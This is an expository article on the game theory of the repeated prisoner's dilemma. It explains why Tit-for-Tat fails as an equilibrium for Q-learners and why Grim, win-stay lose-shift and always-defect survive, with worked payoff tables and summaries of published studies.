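Always-cooperate is thus the best response, and Tit-for-Tat makes the wrong move after CD and DD. Retaliating after CD lowers the player's total by only 0.7 if the player plays optimally afterward, so a learner needs fairly accurate estimates to notice the mistake. The loss is larger if both players keep following Tit-for-Tat. After CD they take turns defecting, and the player who retaliates first earns 26.3 in total instead of 30. After DD they defect forever and earn 10 each, although either could have earned 27 by always cooperating from then on.

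A less patient learner gives the future benefit less weight. Usui and Ueda's general formulas put the thresholds for the tournament payoffs at 2/3 and 1/4. For one value of γ in each range, the comparison is:

| γ | Future benefit of cooperating | Best move after own C (defecting gains 2 now) | Best move after own D (defecting gains 1 now) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | C | C | Always cooperate |
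| 0.5 | 1.67 | D | C | Alternate |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | D | D | Always defect |

When the discount factor is between 1/4 and 2/3, the learner does best by alternating between defecting when the Tit-for-Tat player cooperates and cooperating when that player retaliates. Below 1/4, the learner values future rewards too little for this to be worthwhile, so it should always defect.

Tit-for-Tat therefore makes different mistakes at different values of γ. Its moves after CD and DD are wrong at γ = 0.9, those after CC and DD at 0.5, and those after CC and DC at 0.2. The usual explanation for its failure, that endless retaliation wastes points, applies to patient players, while impatient players should defect even after mutual cooperation.

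Repeating one's last move is never the best response with the tournament payoffs, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, defecting instead gains 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. For γ between 1/2 and 2/3, the learner's best response is then to repeat its last move. Someone watching two players cooperate under this strategy could not tell it from Tit-for-Tat.

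### When both moves are worth the same

The same comparison shows when Tit-for-Tat can be a best response to itself. The learner must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, both when the other player is about to cooperate and when it is about to defect. The future benefit of cooperating is the same in both situations, so the immediate gain from defecting must be the same too, which requires T − R = P − S, or T + S = R + P. This gain must also equal the future benefit, γ(V(C) − V(D)). If the learner is indifferent, we can calculate V(C) and V(D) as though it always cooperated, which gives V(C) − V(D) = R − S. The second condition is therefore γ(R − S) = T − R, or γ = (T − R)/(R − S), which is the exception Usui and Ueda found.

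The payoffs in Axelrod's tournament don't meet the first condition, since 5 + 0 does not equal 3 + 1. Tit-for-Tat therefore fails there at every discount factor.

A donation game, in which each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit, always meets the first condition. If a player gives up 1 to give the other 3, then T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, so T + S = R + P = 2. The required discount factor is (3 − 2)/(2 + 1) = 1/3. At that discount factor, a learner that cooperates gives up 1 now and the Tit-for-Tat player gives it 3 in the next round, which is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 today, so it breaks even whatever either player did before. The learner should therefore always cooperate at γ = 0.34 and always defect at γ = 0.33.

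Even at exactly 1/3, I would not call Tit-for-Tat a stable outcome of learning. Usui and Ueda's definition requires the chosen move to be strictly better than the alternative, but here the two are tied. Every other strategy is just as good a response, so a learner has no reason to return to Tit-for-Tat after a small error in its Q-values changes one of its moves.

### From Tit-for-Tat to always-defect

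The players now take turns learning, as in Usui and Ueda's model, with γ = 0.9 and the tournament payoffs. The last column gives the payoffs per round once play, starting from mutual cooperation, has settled.

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Tit-for-Tat | Tit-for-Tat | 3 and 3 |
| Player 1 learns | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-Tat | 3 and 3 |
| Player 2 learns | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | 0 and 5 |
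| Player 1 learns again | Always-defect | Always-defect | 1 and 1 |

The first step has no visible effect as long as neither player explores or makes a mistake, because player 1 still cooperates every round. But player 1 no longer retaliates against defection, so player 2 learns to defect every round. Player 1 then does best by defecting too. After that, neither player can improve any of its moves, so learning stops.

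Less patient players also end up defecting permanently. Any best response to Tit-for-Tat depends only on the learner's own last move, so a player that adopts one stops reacting to its opponent. The opponent cannot influence it and should therefore always defect, and the best response to always-defect is always-defect. Unless two moves are exactly tied, a pair of Tit-for-Tat players reaches permanent defection after at most three turns of learning, at every discount factor.

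This path depends on the players taking turns learning. If both learn at once, they may pass through different pairs of strategies. For example, both may become more forgiving before either discovers that it can exploit the other.

Biologists and economists have described a similar path for populations. In a group of Tit-for-Tat players that never make mistakes, always-cooperate earns as much as Tit-for-Tat, so its share can grow by chance. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, players who always defect can exploit them and spread. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) partly credits the finding that Tit-for-Tat is not evolutionarily stable to work by Selten and Hammerstein in 1984.

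Imhof and colleagues modelled this process in a population of fixed size whose members occasionally make the wrong move. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, each offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, and a few offspring mutate, switching to another strategy at random. In a large population with rare mutations, Tit-for-Tat wins if always-defect is the only alternative. If always-cooperate is also available, the population spends almost all its time at always-defect instead.

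Mistakes also give always-cooperate a direct advantage over Tit-for-Tat. With the tournament payoffs and a 1% error rate, Imhof and colleagues' formulas give an always-cooperate player an average of about 2.96 points a round against Tit-for-Tat, compared with 2.25 for a second Tit-for-Tat player. A Q-learner likewise discovers through exploration that cooperating after CD earns more than defecting, so it doesn't have to arrive at always-cooperate by chance.

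### What a single mistake does

Suppose two Tit-for-Tat players, A and B, have been cooperating, and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B retaliates while A cooperates again, because A is copying B's move from round 2. A then retaliates in round 4. Without another mistake, the two keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

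Usui and Ueda explain their result with this sequence. An always-cooperate player in A's place would cooperate in round 4 instead of retaliating, which would restore mutual cooperation.

Further mistakes don't reliably repair the damage. During alternating defections, a mistake by the player who was about to defect restores mutual cooperation. If the other player makes the mistake, both defect, and they go on defecting until one cooperates by accident, which brings back the alternation. The two kinds of mistake are equally likely, so the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating defections and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is

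(1/4) × 3 + (1/2) × 2.5 + (1/4) × 1 = 2.25 points a round.

Imhof and colleagues write this as (R + S + T + P)/4, the average of the four payoffs. The error rate does not appear in the formula. If mistakes are ten times rarer, each phase lasts ten times as long, but the share of time spent in each stays the same.

However, 2.25 is a long-run average, and a player who discounts future payoffs may give the long run little weight. If each player makes the wrong move one time in a hundred, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds on average. At γ = 0.9, a payoff fifty rounds away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one. Two such players who start by cooperating can therefore expect a discounted total much closer to 30 than to 22.5.

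People use strategies like Tit-for-Tat even when mistakes are common. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which noise sometimes changed participants' chosen moves. Many participants adopted strategies from the Tit-for-Tat family, although these were not equilibria of the game.

### Why Tit-for-Tat can still be a Nash equilibrium

When γ is above 2/3, Tit-for-Tat makes the wrong move only after CD or DD. Two Tit-for-Tat players that make no mistakes never reach either state, so the pair is still a Nash equilibrium.

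A learner that never explored could stay at this equilibrium indefinitely. Suppose its Q-table initially ranks the moves as Tit-for-Tat does, with values of 10 for cooperating and 8 for defecting in CC. It cooperates with its Tit-for-Tat opponent, and the value for cooperating gradually rises to 30. The value for defecting stays at 8, although defecting is worth 29.3, and the rows for the other three states never change. The learner keeps playing Tit-for-Tat because it never gets evidence about most of its strategy.

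That would be true of many other strategies. Eight of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies cooperate after mutual cooperation, including Grim and always-cooperate. A learner that started with any of them and never explored would make the same moves against Tit-for-Tat and receive the same payoffs. Staying with Tit-for-Tat in these conditions therefore reflects little besides the initial Q-values.

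One exploratory defection starts an alternation between DC and CD, and the next exploratory move leads to either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. As long as the learner otherwise follows Tit-for-Tat, it spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states in the long run, however rarely it explores. Half of its rounds therefore start in the two states where Tit-for-Tat's move is wrong. Against Grim, by contrast, the first defection prevents the learner from ever returning to CC.

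### The older result on subgame perfection

Economists showed decades before these learning models that Tit-for-Tat usually isn't a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions under which it is. They studied reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's past moves. Tit-for-Tat is the best-known example.

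Their proof depends on a principle they call subgame parity. If two different histories leave player 2 with the same plan for the rest of the game, player 1 has the same opportunities after both. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 gets the highest payoff it can after each history, so its future payoff must be the same after both.

If player 2 uses Tit-for-Tat, its plan is the same after CC as after CD, since player 1 cooperated in both. But if player 1 also uses Tit-for-Tat, then with the tournament payoffs and γ = 0.9, player 1 earns 30 after CC and 26.3 after CD. Player 2's plan is also the same after DC as after DD, but player 1 earns 23.7 after DC and only 10 after DD. Setting player 1's payoffs equal within each pair gives two equations, and solving them leads to the same exception that Usui and Ueda found 33 years later, in which any sequence of moves is a best response to Tit-for-Tat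 after any history. Kalai and colleagues describe an equilibrium of this kind as "in a sense, accidental", because it depends on a coincidence between the payoffs and the discount factor.

In an earlier analysis by Robert Aumann, Tit-for-Tat, with cooperation in every round, stood out among the equilibria. According to *Reactive Strategies* (2021), Aumann gave each player only eight strategies (four ways of responding to the other player's last move, each with two possible opening moves) and did not discount future payoffs. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with their own result, which uses discounting and allows players to deviate to any strategy.

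They also proved a more general result for the case where player 2 uses a reactive strategy with a memory of any length and player 1 uses any strategy. If the pair remains subgame-perfect as player 1's discount factor varies over even a very narrow range, both players must defect in every round.

The proof compares two histories in which player 1 made the same moves but player 2 made different ones. Player 2 ignores its own past moves, so its plan is the same after both histories, and by subgame parity player 1 must earn the same total after both. Different sequences of payoffs can add up to the same total at a single discount factor, but if the totals are equal across a whole range of discount factors, the payoffs must be equal in every round. Each of the four outcomes gives player 1 a different payoff, so both players' moves in every round must also be the same after either history. Player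 2's past moves therefore have no effect on what happens later. Since player 2 gains nothing by cooperating, it always defects, and player 1's best response is to do the same.

This rules out many relatives of Tit-for-Tat, including the sample program from Axelrod's first tournament that defects only after two defections in a row. It doesn't cover strategies that randomise, such as Generous Tit-for-Tat. Among strategies that never randomise, cooperation can be subgame-perfect over a range of discount factors only if both players also take their own past moves into account, as Grim and win-stay, lose-shift do.

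## The three strategies that survive mutual learning

Grim and win-stay, lose-shift both depend on a player's own last move, and they are the only cooperative strategies with one round of memory that two learners have no reason to change. Usui and Ueda showed this by testing all sixteen deterministic strategies. They gave each strategy to both players, assumed that its move was the better one in every state, and solved the Bellman equation for the eight Q-values. Then they checked whether the solution agreed with the assumption. For instance, if a strategy cooperates after CC, cooperating in CC must be worth more than defecting.

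Three strategies pass over a range of discount factors:

| Strategy | Condition | Tournament payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) | Usui and Ueda's payoffs (T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | none | every γ | every γ |
| Grim | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) | γ > 1/2 | γ > 2/5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) | never | γ > 2/3 |

Ten of the other thirteen fail outright. The remaining three, including Tit-for-Tat, could pass only if two moves had exactly the same value.

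### Why the other strategies fail

We can reach the same result without solving any equations. Against any opponent that remembers only one round, as against Tit-for-Tat, the learner's best move depends only on what the opponent is about to do, because both players' moves in the current round determine the payoff and the next state.

Now suppose both players use the same strategy, and it prescribes different moves after CD and DC, as Tit-for-Tat does. After a one-sided defection, one player is in state CD and the other in DC, so one cooperates while the other defects. For both moves to be optimal, defecting must be the best reply to a player who is about to cooperate, and cooperating must be the best reply to one who is about to defect. But after CC, both players are in the same state, so they make the same move. If both cooperate, cooperating must be the best reply to a cooperator. If both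 defect, defecting must be the best reply to a defector. Either case contradicts the best replies required after a one-sided defection.

A strategy can therefore survive only if it makes the same move after CD and DC, as eight of the sixteen do. Four of these eight cooperate after CD and DC, so a player can exploit them by defecting in every round. Each one-sided defection earns the defector 5 and leads the other player to cooperate again.

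That leaves four strategies that defect after a one-sided defection, and three of them survive. The fourth cooperates only after mutual defection, so two copies of it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a round where both would cooperate, a player can defect and get 5 points instead of 3. This does not reduce the player's later payoffs, because either way both players defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that.

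Usui and Ueda tested only pairs in which both players use the same strategy, and left open whether two different strategies could form an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer consider all 256 possible pairs and list the same three equilibria and no asymmetric ones. Their learners do not spend equal time at each equilibrium. Neither result covers strategies that randomise, such as Generous Tit-for-Tat.

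### How win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a mistake

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if the two players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves. With Usui and Ueda's payoffs and γ = 0.9, a learner facing this strategy has the following values:

| Last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Moves matched (CC or DD) | 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 | 6 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 39.3 |
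| Moves differed (CD or DC) | 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 40 = 33.3 | 1 + 0.9 × 40 = 37 |

After both players make the same move, the other player cooperates next. Defecting then earns the learner 2 points more than cooperating, but both players defect in the following round, and the learner gets 1 point instead of 4. Discounted by one round, that 3-point loss is worth 2.7, so defecting lowers the learner's total by 0.7.

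After mismatched moves, the other player is about to defect. If the learner defects too, their moves match and cooperation returns in the next round. If the learner cooperates, it gets 0 and creates another mismatch, which delays cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore prescribes the best move in all four states.

Suppose that two such players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake. A receives the highest payoff, so it defects again. B receives the lowest payoff, so it switches to defection. Both now get 1, a bad payoff, and both switch back to cooperation. A's second defection helps restore cooperation because it coincides with B's, so both players switch together. Two Tit-for-Tat players would instead fall into alternating defections, because A would return to cooperation just as B retaliated.

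Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this because both players react to the same fact. A one-sided defection is DC for A and CD for B, but both can see that their moves differed. They therefore make the same next move whatever happened before. Here is what follows one slip by A when each strategy meets its copy, with A's move first:

| Both players' strategy | Slip | Next round | Two rounds later | Three rounds later | Average payoff from then on (tournament payoffs) |
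|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | 3 |
| Grim | DC | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Always-defect | CD | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Tit-for-Tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.5 |
| Always-cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC | 3 |

Always-cooperate recovers even faster, but it never punishes a deliberate defector. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robust cooperative strategy should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, correct errors and retaliate against defection. It finds that win-stay, lose-shift is the only strategy with one round of memory that does all three.

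The recovery depends on two features of the game. Usui and Ueda assume that both players see every move correctly. If one player misread a move, the two could disagree about whether their moves had matched, and the proof would no longer apply. The players must also move simultaneously. Imhof and colleagues point out that win-stay, lose-shift does not correct errors when players take turns.

### Grim after a mistake

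Grim requires less patience than win-stay, lose-shift because its punishment never ends. With Usui and Ueda's payoffs and γ = 0.9, cooperating after CC is worth 40 to a learner facing Grim, while defecting is worth only 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. In the other three states, the Grim player defects forever, so the learner can get 10 by also defecting, or 9 by cooperating once first. Grim therefore passes the learning test, by a wide margin after CC.

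However, players who pass the test may not keep cooperating. Suppose two Grim players each make the wrong move one time in a hundred. A single mistake ends their cooperation, and they return to it only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which happens once in 10,000 rounds of defection. In the long run, they both cooperate in about one round in 200. With the tournament payoffs, they average slightly more than 1 point a round. At the same error rate, two win-stay, lose-shift players average about 2.95 by Imhof and colleagues' formula, while two Tit-for-Tat players average 2.25.

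A Grim pair that explores or makes mistakes would thus look much like a pair of always-defect players. The two strategies differ only in their response to CC, which such a Grim pair rarely reaches.

### Where win-stay, lose-shift came from

Win-stay, lose-shift became known through biology. In *Nature*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated populations of strategies that cooperated with different probabilities after each outcome, with mutation and selection changing the mix over time. They had not expected win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, to do so well. They attributed its success to two advantages over Tit-for-Tat: it corrects occasional mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators.

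Win-stay, lose-shift protects its population from defectors by exploiting unconditional cooperators. A Tit-for-Tat population gradually fills with these cooperators, which lets defectors invade. When a win-stay, lose-shift player defects against an unconditional cooperator by mistake, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another mistake interrupts the run. With the tournament payoffs and a 1% error rate, Imhof and colleagues' formulas give the cooperator about 1.5 points a round and the win-stay, lose-shift player almost 4. Against Tit-for-Tat, the cooperator averages 2.96.

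The same feature protects a pair of learners. A patient opponent of Tit-for-Tat learns to always cooperate, and the Tit-for-Tat player can then learn to exploit it. But an opponent of win-stay, lose-shift learns to defect after a mismatch, because defecting there is worth 37 and cooperating only 33.3.

Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against always-defect because it cooperates after every round of mutual defection, so the defector gets 5 in every second round. Imhof and colleagues examined how much this matters in the donation game, using a large population with rare mutations. When always-defect, always-cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and win-stay, lose-shift all competed, win-stay, lose-shift took over if the benefit to the other player was more than twice the cost of cooperating. Otherwise always-defect took over. Tit-for-Tat never took over, but it could help win-stay, lose-shift by invading a population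 of defectors first. Without Tit-for-Tat, win-stay, lose-shift had to displace the defectors by itself, which required a benefit of at least three times the cost.

In the donation game, Usui and Ueda's threshold on γ for win-stay, lose-shift is c/(b − c), which is below 1 exactly when b is more than twice c. Evolution in Imhof and colleagues' model also requires b to be more than twice c, but learners must be patient enough as well. If b is three times c, for example, γ must be above 1/2.

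### Why it fails with Axelrod's payoffs

The ratio (T − R)/(R − P) is the number of rounds of mutual defection needed to punish a player enough to cancel its gain from defecting once against a cooperator, if future payoffs count in full. With the tournament payoffs, the defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each round of punishment, so one round is exactly enough without discounting. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for exactly one round, but that round comes after the gain, so the defector's discounted loss is less than 2 for any γ below 1.

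A learner that faces win-stay, lose-shift in Axelrod's game therefore does best by always defecting. Its payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, averaging 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation. But the 5 comes before the 1, so at γ = 0.9 the sequence is worth about 31.05, compared with 30 for cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift fails only narrowly, and the result depends on the exact payoffs. If mutual cooperation earned 3.2 points instead of 3, the strategy would survive for γ above about 0.82.

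Mistakes do not help win-stay, lose-shift survive in Axelrod's game. With a 1% error rate and no discounting, always-defect averages 2.985 points against win-stay, lose-shift under Imhof and colleagues' formulas, while a second win-stay, lose-shift player averages 2.95.

With the payoffs from the tournament that made Tit-for-Tat famous, the only equilibria for two learners with one round of memory are Grim and always-defect. If the discount factor γ is 1/2 or less, always-defect is the only one. Such learners therefore have no equilibrium in which they cooperate and also recover from a mistake.

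### Testing the thresholds with Q-learning

Usui and Ueda tested their results with Q-learners that had a learning rate of 0.2 and an exploration rate of 0.01, averaging the Q-values over 1,000 runs. In their model the players take turns learning. Each published experiment covers one turn, in which one player learns against a fixed opponent.

Against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, the learner adopted the same strategy at γ = 0.9 and always-defect at γ = 0.2, as the theory predicts. Its table entry for cooperating after CD approached the correct value slowly, because the learner rarely tried cooperating there once it had found that defecting was better.

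Against Grim, the learner ended up playing Grim at both discount factors. This was wrong at γ = 0.2, where a single update had left the value of defecting after CC far too low. That value was also too low at γ = 0.9, where one update brings it only to 1.2 instead of the correct 15, but the learner still made the right move because cooperating after CC is better at γ = 0.9. The correct result there is therefore weak evidence for the threshold, since the learner would probably have cooperated whether or not γ was high enough.

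When the Grim player made occasional errors, the learner adopted Grim at γ = 0.9 and always-defect at γ = 0.2. These runs support the theory much better, because the learner's strategy changed with the discount factor as predicted.

### Two rounds of memory

Ueda found a condition that any deterministic strategy with two rounds of memory must meet to form an equilibrium with its copy, instead of testing all 65,536 such strategies. The condition follows from the fact that if the opponent's next move after a given last round is the same whatever happened in the round before, the learner's best move does not depend on the earlier round either.

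When both players use the same strategy, this has two consequences:

- After CC or DD, the strategy must make the same move whether the round before was CD or DC. The two players see that earlier round from opposite sides, so they would otherwise make different moves.
- After a one-sided defection, the two players' moves must either agree for every possible earlier round or differ for every possible earlier round.

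This leaves 2,048 strategies, one in 32. Many of these are not equilibria. Tit-for-Tat itself meets the condition when we write it as a strategy with two rounds of memory, since its response never depends on the earlier round and the two players always make different moves after a one-sided defection. Ueda therefore had to solve the Bellman equation for individual candidates, and found three that form equilibria:

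| Strategy | When it cooperates | Tournament payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Grim | Both players cooperated two rounds ago | γ > 0.707 |
| Delayed win-stay, lose-shift | Their moves matched two rounds ago | never |
| All-or-None | Their moves matched in each of the last two rounds | γ > 0.618 |

The delayed strategies ignore the last round and react to the one before. When both players use the same delayed strategy, they are in effect playing two separate games, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. Within each game, consecutive moves are two rounds apart, so the discount factor is γ² instead of γ. The thresholds for γ are therefore the square roots of those for ordinary Grim and win-stay, lose-shift, which makes them higher and cooperation harder to sustain.

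All-or-None punishes for longer. After a one-sided defection, both players defect for two rounds, then return to cooperation because their moves have matched twice in a row. With the tournament payoffs, a defector gains 2 points and then loses 2γ + 2γ² during the punishment. At γ = 0.9 the loss is 3.42 points, which exceeds the gain and so deters defection. In Axelrod's game, an equilibrium in which learners cooperate and recover from mistakes is therefore possible with two rounds of memory but not with one.

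Ueda proved that a learner gains nothing by remembering more rounds than its opponent. Grim and always-defect therefore remain possible outcomes however many rounds the learners remember, as does win-stay, lose-shift with suitable payoffs. Longer memory can add equilibria without removing any.

Ueda left open which other strategies with two rounds of memory form equilibria. Hilbe and colleagues had already searched all 65,536 deterministic ones in a somewhat different setting, the donation game with a 1% error rate and no discounting. For each strategy, they checked whether any of the others could earn at least as much against it. Errors eventually produce every possible history, so a strategy could not pass just because play never reached the situations where it moves badly.

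When the benefit of cooperation is between one and ten times its cost, Hilbe and colleagues found eleven stable strategies that cooperate with their copies almost all the time. Four are equivalent to All-or-None when errors are rare, and four to ordinary win-stay, lose-shift. The other three are delayed versions of win-stay, lose-shift. Another fifteen stable strategies lead to mutual defection, including always-defect and Grim. Eight more alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a further group can stay in one of these states for long periods until a particular sequence of errors moves the players to the other.

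The eleven cooperative strategies all defect if the players' moves differed in both of the last two rounds. When two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, their moves differ in every round, and one of them always cooperates in the next round.

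## Which strategy two Q-learners reach when both learn at once

Always-defect and Grim are stable once two learners reach them, and so is win-stay, lose-shift with suitable payoffs. To predict what the learners will do, we also need to know how often they reach each one. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) suggests looking at an equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Learners that start at random are more likely to reach an equilibrium with a larger basin.

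Sandholm and Crites studied two reinforcement learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1996. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, list them among the researchers who argue that independent learners are unlikely to start cooperating. Most of Barfuss and Meylahn's own simulated learners ended up cooperating, and they suspect that Sandholm and Crites used too few rounds and too little exploration to see this.

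### Switching straight to the best response

Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One*, used computer algebra to work out what happens when each player knows the other's current strategy and immediately switches to the best response. They drew a graph of all 256 pairs of memory-one strategies, with an arrow from each pair to the pair that results when both players switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, exactly three pairs have an arrow back to themselves, and these absorbing states are the three known equilibria. At some discount factors, the players can also cycle between pairs. Across the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and hawk-dove, the only pair that could be an equilibrium in all three games was the one in which both players use win-stay, lose-shift.

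We can follow the arrows by hand for the payoffs T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, with γ = 0.9 and no exploration.

| Where the players end up | Starting pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 169 | 66% |
| A cycle | 82 | 32% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 1.6% |
| Grim | 1 | 0.4% |

Thirteen of the sixteen strategies lead to always-defect within three switches. Tit-for-Tat takes two, switching first to always-cooperate and then to always-defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is the best response only to itself and to its exact opposite, which cooperates after the players' moves differed and defects after they matched. Both players must therefore start with one of these two strategies to reach win-stay, lose-shift, which leaves four possible starting pairs. Barfuss and Meylahn report that the share of starting pairs that reach it never exceeds 4 in 256 for any payoffs, discount factor or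 exploration rate.

The cycles arise because both players switch at the same moment. If one plays Grim and the other always-defect, each switches to the best response to the other's strategy, so they repeatedly swap strategies. If only one of them switched, both would have the same strategy and the cycle would end. In *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (2025), Meylahn analysed the Decentralized Q-learning algorithm, in which players keep their strategies fixed for long phases and do not always switch when a phase ends. He proved that it converges in the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory and in two other games, and calculated the probability of reaching each equilibrium.

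No arrow leads to Tit-for-Tat, because it is not the best response to any of the sixteen strategies. A learner's best move depends only on what its opponent is about to do. Tit-for-Tat's moves could therefore be best only if the opponent made one move after cooperating (CC or DC) and the other after defecting (CD or DD). Such an opponent's next move depends only on its own last move, so the learner cannot influence it and should always defect.

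This holds for all payoffs and discount factors, even if the opponent explores. A Q-learner can still adopt Tit-for-Tat temporarily while its Q-values are changing, but it will not settle on that strategy against a fixed memory-one opponent.

### Smaller steps and random fluctuations

Real learners estimate the values of their moves from experience and adjust those estimates gradually. Barfuss and Meylahn separated the effects of exploration, gradual adjustment and chance, using Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next state by its higher entry, while Expected SARSA averages the two entries, weighted by how often the learner makes each move, including when it explores. They set R = 1 and P = 0, and one of their two main examples has T = 1.5 and S = −0.2.

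Exploration makes win-stay, lose-shift harder to sustain. It is an equilibrium only if

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

In the example, γ must exceed 0.51 at ε = 0.01, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. Above about ε = 0.33, no discount factor is high enough. When players move at random more often, a player's own move has less effect on whether cooperation or punishment follows, so the threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent.

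Barfuss and Meylahn then removed chance from the learning process by updating each table with exact average payoffs, so that only the starting values were random. With a learning rate of 1, each player switches straight to the best response, which almost never leads to win-stay, lose-shift. When the learning rate and exploration rate were both below 0.1, up to 40–50% of starting tables led to win-stay, lose-shift. At higher rates, more than half led to always-defect. The players have perfect information at every learning rate, so the large increase in cooperation comes from acting on only part of that information at a time.

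Finally, they reintroduced chance by having each player keep its strategy for a batch of rounds and then update its table from the results. Smaller batches give noisier estimates, so the batch size controls the amount of chance. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and batches of 4,096 or 2,048 rounds, the share of 1,000 runs at win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%. The shares at always-defect and Grim first rose and then fell, which implies that many pairs reached one of these equilibria and later left it.

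Barfuss and Meylahn say that chance doubles the figure from the 40–50% they calculated without it. But they calculated that 40–50% with learning rates below 0.1. At α = 0.3, learning without chance leads to win-stay, lose-shift less than half the time, so chance may more than double the figure at that learning rate. The result also held for many other batch sizes and learning rates, though not at ε = 0.3, where cooperation was low.

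The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds to learn to cooperate, and learners that updated after every round needed about a million. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learners find cooperative equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm.

Barfuss and Meylahn suspected that random fluctuations help learners cooperate because they make learners leave always-defect and Grim more easily than win-stay, lose-shift. They had no theory of how easily learners leave each equilibrium.

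### One table for both players

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can get from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift, but their proof assumes that both players use the same Q-table. After every round, the algorithm updates one entry of that table, using player 1's payoff.

Their main examples use T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. These payoffs strongly favour cooperation, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 1.8. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for any γ above 0.125, but it is never an equilibrium in Axelrod's game.

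The simplest version of the proof has no exploration. Both players start in state DD with a table that prescribes defection everywhere, and the starting values must satisfy

5 < Q(DD, C) < 6.5 < Q(CC, C) < 9

The outer numbers are the values of defecting together forever, 2/0.4 = 5, and of cooperating together forever, 3.6/0.4 = 9. The middle number is the value of defecting after CC if the players then alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The value of defecting after DD must also start below Q(CC, C). Bertrand and colleagues call this start optimistic because the initial values in the table are higher than what the players will earn.

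Suppose that the entries for cooperating and defecting are 6 and 7 after DD, and 8 and 8.5 after CC. With a learning rate of 0.1, the players then go through three strategies:

| Rounds | What the players do | Which entry changes the strategy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | Defect every round | Defecting after DD falls from 7 to just below 6 | Always-defect |
| 18–21 | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Defecting after CC falls from 8.5 to 7.99 | Lose-shift |
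| From 22 | Cooperate every round | None; cooperating after CC rises from 8 towards 9 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

At first, both players defect and receive 2 points each round, and the value of defecting after mutual defection (DD) falls towards 5. Once it drops below 6, cooperating after DD has the higher value. Both players use the same table, so both cooperate and receive 3.6 points. But defecting still has the higher value after mutual cooperation (CC), so they return to DD. This strategy of cooperating only after DD is called lose-shift. It is not an equilibrium, and while the players follow it, the value of defecting after CC falls towards 6.5. When it drops below 8, they start cooperating after CC as well, and their strategy no longer changes.

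Both switches depend on the starting Q-values. If the Q-value of cooperating after DD started below 5, the Q-value of defecting would never fall below it, and the players would defect forever. If the Q-value of cooperating after CC started below 6.5, the players could get stuck in lose-shift.

Without exploration, two players that share one Q-table always make the same move as each other, so they never reach CD or DC. Their final strategy defects in those states only because the initial table already did. The proof therefore shows how they learn to cooperate after CC and DD, but not how they learn to punish a defector.

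Bertrand and colleagues also proved a version with exploration. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate are small enough, the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The theorem doesn't establish that they keep using that strategy. It also counts lose-shift as cooperative, along with win-stay, lose-shift, although two lose-shift players defect in every other round. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, repeated 100 times for each combination of settings, smaller learning and exploration rates made cooperation more likely.

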